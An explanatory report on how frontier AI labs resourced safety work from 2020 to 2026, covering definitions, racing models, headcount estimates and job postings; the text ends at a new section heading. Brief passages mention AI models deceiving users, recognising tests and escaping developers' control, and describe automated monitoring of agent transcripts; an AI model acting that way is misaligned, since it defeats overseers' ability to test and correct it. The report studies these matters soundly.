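# Safety resourcing at frontier AI labs as their models grew more capable, 2020–2026

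## What counts as safety resourcing and how to measure it

Safety resourcing is the people, computing power, money and time that an AI company gives to finding and reducing the risks of its own models. Those risks include a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and a model pursuing goals its developers never intended and escaping their control. Safety work competes for staff and chips with building a more capable model and serving the paying customers of the current one. Between 2020 and 2026, models went from writing passable paragraphs to doing a good part of their developers' own research. People dispute whether safety work kept up, partly because they use the same words for different quantities.

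A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The five that matter most here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a set of estimates, covers the same five as the developers with the most computing power in 2025 and 2026, listing xAI under its newer name, SpaceXAI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and some of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

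A lab may be only part of a company. Google rents much of its computing power to other firms or assigns it to other parts of the business, so Google DeepMind cannot use it. A safety share calculated against Google's resources would therefore be very different from one calculated against Google DeepMind's.

### From GPT-3 to the models of late 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3, a language model that can write essays and simple code from a short prompt |
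| 2021 | Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a free chatbot that finds a mass public within weeks |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; Anthropic releases its first Claude model the same day |
| April–July 2023 | Google merges its two AI laboratories into Google DeepMind; Elon Musk launches xAI; Meta lets the public download its Llama 2 model |
| September 2024 | OpenAI previews o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before answering |
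| January 2025 | DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases R1, a reasoning model close to o1 in ability, for anyone to download |
| Late 2026 | The strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 |

In 2020 a lab lost little by holding a model back, because hardly anyone was buying. ChatGPT created a market in which a delay could lose customers to a rival, and R1 suggested that a lead over the followers might last only months. The lead still seems to be short. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 the best downloadable model did as well on tests of hacking ability as the closed models had six or seven months earlier. Spending also grew sharply. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute (computing power) and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

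Claude "led" about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, according to company figures cited in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

### People, compute, money, time and authority

Safety staff are employees whose main job is alignment research (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), testing for dangerous capabilities, or building safeguards. Content moderators, security engineers and policy staff also make products safer, but counting them can raise a company's safety headcount even if it has hired no alignment researchers. Any headcount should therefore come with a list of the roles it includes.

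Headcount is also becoming a poorer measure of how much work gets done. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that labs track how many researchers they have, partly because a fall may mean that AI systems have taken over some of the work. A safety team of constant size may do far more work than it did two years ago, but so may a team building new models. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the gains differ between safety teams and other teams.

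Compute is easier to add up in principle. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model, divides a lab's chips among customers, capability research and safety research, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. Safety compute here also includes testing and monitoring. Most safety money is spent on salaries and chips, so adding a compute pledge to a budget figure risks counting the same resource twice. The spending not already counted under staff or compute is mainly grants to outside researchers and contracts with outside testers.

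Testing time is the number of days or weeks that internal or outside testers have with a model before its release. Extra staff can only partly make up for too little time, because some faults appear only after long use, and a fault found on the last day can't be fixed before release unless the lab delays it.

A safety team also needs the authority to delay a release, which headcount and budget figures don't capture. Part of that authority is written into company structure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a trust whose members have no financial stake and can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Such arrangements determine who can replace the directors,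 but not whether a testing team's objection would stop an imminent launch. Outsiders usually learn that only when such a case becomes public.

### Level, share and need

Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, including 50 safety staff, and a few years later has 5,000 employees, including 150 safety staff. The level, meaning the absolute amount, has tripled, while the share, meaning that amount divided by the lab's total, has fallen from 5 percent to 3 percent. The chief executive could truthfully announce the first change and a departing researcher could truthfully complain about the second, but neither change shows whether 150 people are enough.

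The share falls whenever safety resources grow more slowly than the lab's total. To stay at 5 percent, the invented lab would have needed 250 safety staff. Maintaining the share is harder for compute, which grows much faster than payrolls. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If a lab growing at Anthropic's rate doubled its spending on safety compute every year, the safety share would still halve every year. Safety compute can also grow quickly while its share stays the same. In Gan's scenario, where a lab's compute doubles every six months, a safety share fixed at 5 percent provides eight times as much compute after eighteen months.

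Whether the level of safety resourcing or its share of a lab's total resources matters more depends on what safety work is like. If it is mostly discovery, such as finding a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its users, the level matters most, because the problem doesn't get harder as the company grows. If it is mostly checking, the share is the better guide, because every new model and product needs its own tests and monitors, and the work grows with the company. Real safety work is a mixture of both, and people who disagree about the labs' record often have an unstated disagreement about the mixture.

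Gan's baseline ties the pace of safety learning to the share of compute that safety gets. It assumes that half of all learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns to compute. Under these assumptions, raising the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Someone who thinks safety work is mainly discovery would want a different equation.

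Need, the amount of safety work that the danger calls for, is separate from both level and share. In Gan's scenario, the lab keeps its safety share at 5 percent through eighteen months of very rapid progress. Its safety compute grows eightfold, yet the probability of a catastrophic loss of control is still 75 percent. Gan takes that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents it as a judgment to reason from, so it isn't evidence of how dangerous any real lab is. The scenario does show that a lab can raise its level of safety resourcing and keep its share steady while still doing far too little safety work. Timing also affects the result in the scenario. Raising the share to about 15 percent throughout, which leaves less for customers, cuts the probability to 58 percent. Concentrating the extra safety work early, with the same loss to customers,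 cuts it to 51 percent.

Need is very hard to quantify outside a model. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, a judgment about need expressed as a share of the budget. Chan and colleagues instead define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets, where oversight means understanding the process and being able to correct it. The gap widens when AI systems make more errors or produce more work, even if no reviewers leave.

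According to IT之家, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts from its own AI agents each week for a closer look, and about 50 of those go on to human reviewers. Whether 50 is enough depends on how well the software ranks the transcripts, which a count of reviewers does not measure.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

Two kinds of document supply much of the public record. One is the safety framework, a lab's published rules for which safeguards it needs at each level of dangerous capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, traces the idea to METR's own proposal in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024,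 and twelve companies had published one by December 2025. California now requires large developers to write, publish and follow one.

In its framework, a lab names a capability that would be dangerous, describes how it will test for it, and commits to certain safeguards once a model has it. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for instance, if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI commits not to release such a model without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then have the safeguards in place even during development. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development, though several labs have since weakened such commitments.

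A lab's framework is the closest it comes to stating its safety needs in advance, because it ties safeguards to how dangerous the model is. But frameworks specify little about resources. METR finds nine elements that recur across them, including security, testing schedules and accountability. None of the nine is a minimum number of safety staff, a budget or an amount of compute, so a lab could fully follow its framework with either a large or a small team.

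A system card, or model card, is the document a lab publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, testing and safeguards. It is often the only account outsiders have of what testers did before a release and what they found. Readers can learn a lot from it about the tests the lab reports, but because the lab writes the card and decides what goes in, they learn almost nothing about any tests it skipped.

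### Why the evidence is thin

No frontier lab publishes a safety budget. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, comes closest, with figures on how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute during a single week in July. As Gan points out, the estimate relies on best-effort labels. It is also a share of research compute alone, so if research used half of all Anthropic's chips, the same work would be 3 percent of the total. Anthropic also cautions that the percentage does not measure the whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model.

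Anthropic itself may not have better figures. In a passage of its registration statement quoted by Gan, the company says it assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". For other labs, even the total is uncertain. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI has to infer their computing power from electricity capacity and spending, and its estimates for Meta and Google DeepMind are especially uncertain.

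"Safety" also has no agreed boundary. Training a chatbot on human ratings makes it less likely to give dangerous instructions, but also makes it a product that people will pay for. One lab may count that work as safety and another as product development. Even an auditor with full access would face this difficulty, since systems for classifying compute use still have to be built, according to Chan and colleagues. Two labs' percentages are therefore hard to compare, and one lab's figures can be safely compared across years only if its definition of safety stayed the same.

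Anyone can count published safety papers, but the count leaves out research that companies keep to themselves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which counted papers from three leading developers, acknowledges this limit. Some safety methods also make models more capable, which gives a company a commercial reason to keep them from competitors. Sometimes work goes unpublished because nobody wants to write the paper. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports limited, anecdotal evidence from current and former employees that labs have also held work back over public relations concerns. The count alone therefore cannot show whether a drop in safety papers reflects less research or less publishing.

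The remaining evidence comes largely from people with a reason to speak. Leaks favour bad news because a researcher who resigns in alarm has more reason to talk to a reporter than one who is content with the size of the team. Company announcements favour good news, since a lab has little reason to announce that an existing safety team has lost half its chips but will announce a new one. These biases do not cancel out, because they affect labs unevenly. Much of the public evidence, and most of the leaked evidence, concerns OpenAI. A lack of evidence about another lab may mean that conditions there are better, that its employees are more discreet, or that the press is less interested.

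Outside scorecards have the same problems. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition, using mostly public documents and reporting, plus a survey that five of the companies completed. xAI was among the four that did not respond. A low grade may therefore reflect poor safety work or poor disclosure. Several reviewers also had strong views on AI risk before they began.

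Some of the data on safety resourcing could improve. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report sensitive figures, such as how they divide their compute, to governments in confidence. These figures might be published only as industry totals. Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors, so that they can check its safety practices and monitor measures such as its compute split.

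## Three readings of the record: falling, rising, and no common trend

People who have read the same announcements, resignation statements and system cards disagree about whether the labs have become more or less committed to safety since 2020. Some think commitment fell as models became more valuable. Others, including executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, think more powerful models have made labs more careful. The labs may instead have moved in different directions, and people who see a single trend may be generalising from the lab they know best. Each view rests on a theory about what a lab gains and loses by being careful.

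### The case that commitment fell

A lab that delays a launch by a week loses a week of revenue from the new model, and perhaps some customers who sign with a rival and stay there. Both losses grow with the market. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) made this argument when the market barely existed. Speed is worth more to a company with rivals close behind, so we should expect such a company to invest less in responsible development. If it cuts its safety work, it gets ahead of its rivals, which gives them a reason to cut theirs too. At worst, the cuts continue until winning is barely worth it.

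There is a similar contest for chip time inside each lab. Serving customers earns a known sum, and training the next model brings the next launch closer. Research on how people might supervise a system cleverer than they are earns nothing this year, and no customer complains if a manager cancels it. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on this problem, Superalignment, wrote on resigning in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. He also wanted much more of the company's effort to go into preparing for the next generations of models, according to a passage that the policy analyst Dean Ball quotes in Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, so his complaint was about the share of effort this work received rather than the total amount.

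The law professor Peter Salib sided with Leike in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024). OpenAI had once gone out of its way to look responsible, with most board seats held by people with no financial stake in it and a promise to give Superalignment a large amount of compute. Now that its user numbers and valuation were soaring, Salib suggested, it was perhaps "simply beginning to act like a normal company". He writes that companies with very dangerous products tend to obfuscate and conceal when threatened with accountability. On this view, we would expect a lab to become less open as its models become more dangerous.

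Racing also limits safety work in ways not reflected in staff counts. AI systems can do some of the safety research, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that faster development leaves less time for the systems at each level of capability to do it. Competition also draws both people and AI systems towards capability work. A lab could therefore keep all its safety researchers and still do less safety work for each step forward in capability.

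### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to the bottom on safety, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e*, the "enmity" between teams, runs from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, lowering *s* by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. It also adds ε to the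 risk of disaster if the team wins, which has probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain, ε*se*/μ, equals the expected loss, ε/*n*. That gives *s* = μ/(*en*), capped at 1. With μ and *e* both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

With half the enmity, the two teams take every precaution, while the five teams still run a 60 percent risk. Information increases the risk. In the original example, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two teams know their own capabilities or everyone's.

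This model doesn't include time, so it can't show by itself that safety fell between 2020 and 2026. In the model, safety falls if more teams enter, if they care more about losing, or if skimping on safety gives them a bigger advantage (a lower μ). More teams did enter, since neither Anthropic nor xAI existed in 2020. It is much less clear what happened to μ. If chips and talent decide who leads, and two weeks of testing hardly matter, then μ is high and labs have little reason to skimp.

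### The case that commitment rose

That model leaves out customers, courts and job applicants, and much of the case for rising commitment rests on them. An AI model that only writes text can embarrass its maker, but an agent that runs code or moves money can do damage that people will sue over. Businesses that give agents such work will also pay more for one that doesn't delete their files. So as AI models do more, more of the work on safety also improves the product. Ball's example is training on human ratings, a safety technique that also made ChatGPT useful.

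Laws have also begun to require some of this work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists transparency laws that his company supported in California, New York and Illinois. He wants the United States to go further and regulate AI models as it regulates aircraft, with mandatory technical tests. Labs can't easily cut work that the law requires. But transparency laws mainly require documents, so they should first affect what labs publish, and they may do little for research that regulators don't ask about.

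Amodei also believes that competition can push standards up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "race to the top", but concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and that a lab in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Amodei has a company to promote, and his mechanism works only for practices that recruits can see from outside. Its effect is also hard to separate from other causes, since rival labs may have adopted similar safety frameworks because they faced the same regulatory pressure, as Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics*.

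Safety work may also have become more productive. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models. If so, a month of safety research yields more than it used to, which gives a lab a reason to do more of it even without outside pressure.

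OpenAI's managers say the need is growing too. In a July 2026 memo that WIRED obtained, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the demands on safety kept increasing because the company was training models faster and "release cycles have come down greatly". Both camps could quote that sentence, since it describes more safety work and less time to do it before each release.

### Does a separate team have more influence?

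Chen's memo also said OpenAI was placing its safety teams under a research executive to give safety an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). Critics replied that a team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product.

Ball had defended a similar move two years earlier, when OpenAI broke up Superalignment. He argued that a separate safety team becomes a kind of internal regulator, an "us vs. them" feeling sets in, and engineers and managers start to discount its warnings. Investigators of the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle disasters found that safety teams had raised the problems behind the accidents and that NASA had ignored them. Ball also argued that a separate team can focus too narrowly. He thinks this happened before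 the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident, where safety staff concentrated on complying with the rules and lost sight of the larger hazards. He says OpenAI has no "Supercapabilities" team because making AI smarter is the whole company's job, and he wants safety to be treated the same way, with some central oversight.

One Hyperdimensional reader objected that Superalignment was a research project and had never acted as a watchdog, so the comparison with safety inspectors failed. Ball called that a fair point but stood by his analysis. Another reader wrote that the shuttle disasters show the danger of ignoring a safety team, not that a company is safer without one. Ball answered that he had nothing against employing safety staff and wanted safety built into every part of development. He also thought it telling that Google DeepMind and Meta had made similar changes.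 But labs under the same commercial pressure would make the same changes whether or not they were good for safety.

Which side is right probably depends on the kind of work. People who check a model before launch benefit from working alongside the engineers who build it. Long-range research isn't tied to a launch, so it is most at risk when its staff report to managers with a release date. Integration also makes safety staff harder to count. A safety team could disappear from the organisation chart while its former members gained influence, and outsiders could distinguish this from neglect only by finding launches that those people had changed or delayed.

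### The case for no common trend

Labs in the same race can have good reasons to behave differently. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. In their "pacing" equilibrium, a firm that is behind always runs at full speed, while the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can support, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. One firm would look careful and the other reckless, though both have the same motives and would behave like the other in its position. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) likewise traces unsafe choices to the trailing player in a two-player race played by people.

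Five labs and four kinds of resource also make twenty possible trends, and outsiders can follow only a few of them, mostly at OpenAI. Even at OpenAI, people can agree on the facts and disagree about the direction of a trend. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, but neither side disputed that senior staff in existing teams now handled areas such as biology and hacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

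If the totals are secret, labs may share a trend that outsiders cannot see, so secrecy alone does not show that there is no common trend. Showing that would require comparable evidence of labs moving in opposite directions, and small differences in speed would not be enough.

### When another week of testing is worth it

Much of the dispute comes down to one comparison. A lab with a finished model gains by testing for another week if

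*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the week's testing uncovers a serious fault that the lab then fixes, *L* is what the lab would lose if the fault got out, and *C* is the cost of a week's delay. Suppose that *p* is 4 percent in the first week and halves every week after that, because testers find the easy faults first. The other numbers below are invented too.

| Model | Loss from a fault (*L*) | Cost of a week's delay (*C*) | Weeks worth testing |
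|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | $100 million | $0.75 million | 3 |
| Later model, delay costs 100 times as much | $10 billion | $75 million | 3 |
| Later model, delay costs 200 times as much | $10 billion | $150 million | 2 |
| Later model, delay costs 40 times as much | $10 billion | $30 million | 4 |

In all three later cases a fault costs the lab a hundred times as much as before, but testing time stays the same in one, falls in another and rises in the last. Greater capability raises both sides of the comparison, and we can't tell from theory alone which rises faster. Capability can also change *p*. Each week of testing is less informative if the model recognises tests, but automated testers can fit more into a week, so a shorter testing period doesn't prove that a lab has become careless.

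*L* covers only the lab's own losses. If a fault would do $10 billion of damage but the lab expects to pay a tenth of that, the first week of testing is worth $40 million to the lab. Delay costs $75 million a week, so the lab would not test at all. The liability argument therefore works only if the penalties labs expect keep up with the revenue they lose by waiting.

*C* depends heavily on what rivals do, because a lab loses few customers if everyone waits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, illustrates this with a model of three labs considering a month's delay. Under a common rule, the labs accept another month if it lowers the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by at least 0.25 percentage points. A lab that is racing the others and decides for itself requires 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 reflect ordinary impatience, 0.5 arise because each lab counts only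 a third of the hazard that its speed adds, and 7.5 come from the contest for commercial leadership. The last figure comes from an assumption rather than a measurement, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their compute into capability research. A racing lab requires 5.0 points when there are two labs and 10.6 when there are four.

Gan's model also shows how safety compute and racing can rise together. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the labs increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving less for customers. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent, but the faster race cancels part of the benefit. Commitment would appear to have risen fivefold if measured by safety compute, though the pace of development might suggest that it had fallen.

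Economists also disagree about whether greater danger slows a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that it does not, however large the catastrophe. Everyone suffers the disaster whoever causes it, so fearing it gives no player a reason to let a rival go first. Fudenberg and Koh get a different result because the firms in their model can observe and respond to each other. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium, and at high levels racing is no longer one.

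As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose profits grow by 5 percent a year if both firms go at full speed, and by 3 percent if they keep to the pace of safety research. If racing carries a risk of disaster above 2 percent a year, the firms do better together at the slower pace, but each has to trust the other to hold back. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the danger is high relative to profits, firms want to stop only if their rivals stop, and that poor monitoring turns this into a war of attrition. Fudenberg and Koh find restraint harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to what a rival does next.

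### Questions that separate the readings

- Did safety staff and safety compute grow as fast as the labs did?
- Did labs deliver the compute and money they promised, even when product teams wanted the same chips?
- After a lab merged a safety team into research, did its members keep doing safety work, and could they still stop a launch? The Next Web suggests watching whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or somebody else discovers it.
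- Did researchers leave because safety lacked resources, or for other reasons? Ball gives little weight to people who had just lost an internal power struggle. One of his readers replied that those who stayed had stock options to think of.
- Did testing periods shrink, and did better tools make up for the lost time?
- Did safety documents become fuller or thinner, and did they change before the law required it?
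- Did any lab knowingly give up revenue, time or its lead for the sake of safety? Amodei says that Anthropic has done so many times. Such cases are especially informative because they show what a lab does when *C* is large.
- Do Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta show the same pattern as OpenAI and Anthropic?

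## Whether safety staff grew as fast as the companies

Frontier labs employ more safety staff than they did in 2020, but their total staff has grown much faster than their known safety teams. The share of employees working on safety has very probably fallen at Anthropic. It has probably fallen at OpenAI too, at least if "safety" means long-range research. The evidence is a handful of counts by people who defined safety work differently, plus some indirect evidence from job advertisements and publications.

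### The early teams

DeepMind has had a team working on AGI safety since 2016, according to *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* (Shah, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Rohin Shah, who helps lead the team, writes that the company has always supported the team's growth, but he gives no figures for the early years.

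Daniela Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president for safety and policy, and her brother Dario, its vice-president of research, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021, according to a Contrary Research profile of the company. The founders set out to build AI systems that people could steer and interpret, so almost anyone at Anthropic in its first years could have claimed to work on safety. A count of safety staff from that time would depend mostly on how people were classified.

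*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), a summary of the team's research published in August 2024, reports that the team grew by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in the first part of 2024, nearly doubling in size (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.9). When a reader asked how large the team was, one of the writers answered that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on who was counted as a member. At those growth rates, the team would have had between 16 and 26 people at the start of 2023.

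That count covers two groups, one that works on alignment and one that tests models for dangerous capabilities and develops Google's safety framework. It excludes people who work on the safety of present-day products or on making models resist deliberate attacks, as well as Gemini Safety, a sister team that trains Google's current models to behave safely. The writer called this boundary "specific but arbitrary" but expected other boundaries to give similar growth rates.

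In early 2025, Shah estimated that Anthropic's safety team was probably much larger than his own, and that OpenAI's had been about the same size as his until people started to leave. OpenAI's AGI safety staff roughly halved in 2024.

### How fast the companies grew

During 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, a newsletter from the technology publication The Information. To keep safety's share of staff constant that year, Anthropic would have needed three and a half times as many safety staff and OpenAI twice as many. Google DeepMind's safety team grew by 39 percent, a rate that would have reduced safety's share of staff at either company. That share may have fallen at Google DeepMind too, because the merger of Google's two AI laboratories that spring brought in many researchers who did other work.

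Hiring continued at a similar pace. Dario Amodei said in November 2024 that Anthropic had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year, according to Contrary Research. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, a short news summary, puts its staff at roughly 5,000 by June 2026. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 by the end of the year, which implies it had a little over 4,000 at the time. Mentat and Intelligibberish are not strong sources, but even if either total is far off, both companies were still many times bigger than at the start of 2023.

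A safety team may be unable to grow that fast even if management funds it generously. Shah wrote in early 2025 that people were by far his team's scarcest resource. He estimated that, for increases of up to 25 percent, adding staff would do about ten times as much good as adding the same percentage of compute. If a team grows by more than that in a short time, he warned, the next recruit can do more harm than good. New researchers need guidance from experienced colleagues, who are scarce. This could explain why safety's share of staff fell without any decision to neglect it, but it does not show that the smaller share was adequate.

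### Olson's count of March 2026

The most widely repeated figure comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) wrote that spending on safety roles looks "like a rounding error" beside the money spent on making models more powerful. She called her tally "a rough estimate". According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent, work full-time on safety. Mentat puts around 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

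Mentat also points out that the count has no stated definition of a safety role and no disclosed method. These omissions matter because, with a total of 11,000, counting 110 more or fewer people as safety staff changes the share by one percentage point.

A public estimate from September 2025 used a much narrower definition. Its compiler tried to count only people doing technical safety research full-time, based on the labs' research agendas and publications, and arrived at 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Those 85 people would be 0.8 percent of Olson's 11,000. Some readers thought the figures were surprisingly small, and the compiler agreed that they might be too low.

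OpenAI uses the word "safety" broadly. Its job advertisement *Data Scientist, Safety* describes safety teams that deal with fraud, abuse and the protection of vulnerable users as well as misuse and misalignment, and it lists Integrity and Product Policy among the teams that contribute. If the four labs had 400 such people whom Olson left out, a number invented here for illustration, safety staff would make up 7 percent of their workforce. A critic and a company spokesperson could therefore quote figures almost nine times apart for the same companies.

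The percentage also depends on which employees the total includes. Sales staff and accountants make up much of a fast-growing company, but a measure of how a lab divides its research talent would exclude them. If a quarter of the 11,000 were researchers and engineers working on models, again an invented figure, Olson's 373 would equal nearly 14 percent of that group.

| Lab | Date | Safety staff | Whom the count includes | Who counted |
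|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Start of 2023 | 16–26 | Alignment and dangerous-capability teams | Calculated from the team's growth rates |
| Google DeepMind | August 2024 | 30–50 | Alignment and dangerous-capability teams | The team itself |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | 40 | Full-time technical safety researchers | Outside estimate |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | 30 | Full-time technical safety researchers | Outside estimate |
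| OpenAI | September 2025 | 15 | Full-time technical safety researchers | Outside estimate |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 200 | No stated definition | Mentat |
| Four labs | March 2026 | About 373 | Full-time safety staff, no stated definition | Olson |

These counts don't form a time series, and the rise at OpenAI from 15 to 200 in six months comes almost entirely from a change of definition. They still put limits on how the share of staff working on safety could have changed. If Google DeepMind had at least 30 of the 170 people left in Olson's count, Anthropic had at most 140. Even if Anthropic had only 2,500 employees that month, half the number reported for June, its safety share would have been under 6 percent. The same share of its 85 employees in early 2023 would have been about five people, and a company whose founders had left OpenAI to build safer AI almost certainly had more than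 that working on safety. If Olson missed half of Anthropic's safety staff, the equivalent in 2023 would still be only nine or ten.

OpenAI's record is harder to assess. If its AGI safety group matched Google DeepMind's at the end of 2023, as Shah's comparison suggests, it had between 22 and 36 people, or 3 to 5 percent of the company. The September 2025 estimate of 15 people would be 0.4 percent of OpenAI's March 2026 staff. Even if the true number was four times higher, the share would be only about 1.5 percent, so the narrow share fell. The broad share was just under 5 percent in March 2026, using Mentat's figure of 200, but there is no comparable earlier count. To hold that share while growing to 8,000 employees, OpenAI would need almost 200 more safety staff by the end of the year.

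### What the labs advertise for

Job advertisements are public and suggest where a company expects to grow. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) compared positions open in early March 2026 with those open a year earlier.

| Share of open positions | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related roles, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
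| Sales and related roles, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Much of the increase came from technical staff who help customers use AI. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development made up 3 percent of its list, which implies about 700 openings in all. Nearly 200 of those would have been in sales and around 50 in research of all kinds, of which safety research could only have been a part.

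Denain and Hutcheson caution that job postings show which jobs a company is trying to fill, not how many staff it has. One advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and a team with 20 openings may be large or may not exist yet. A company building its first big sales force will advertise heavily for salespeople even if it treats its researchers well. Some teams also rarely advertise. Shah's team said in early 2025 that it would probably not hold a second public hiring round that year, so anyone checking the careers page in the autumn might have found few safety openings at a lab that had just hired several people.

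The study has no separate category for safety roles, but two less formal surveys do. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a personal newsletter whose writer had Claude sort the advertisements, found the most safety roles at Anthropic and few at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's alignment team was not publicly hiring. *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an anonymous survey from May 2026, found 58 openings at OpenAI in trust and safety, a label companies usually use for work against fraud, abuse and harmful content. It also found 195 openings in sales, or 29 percent of the total, which implies about 9 percent for trust and safety. The sales figure is close to Denain and Hutcheson's, which is some reason to trust how the survey categorized jobs. If both surveys are roughly right, OpenAI was advertising about as many jobs in trust and safety as in all research.

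Axios' *Help wanted* (2026), published in July, reports that labs wanted to strengthen their safety teams as their models became more powerful. OpenAI was offering a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. The salary suggests that OpenAI badly wanted to fill the post, but one job hardly changes the share of staff working on safety. Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, which researchers could use to track safety roles month by month.

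### What the labs publish

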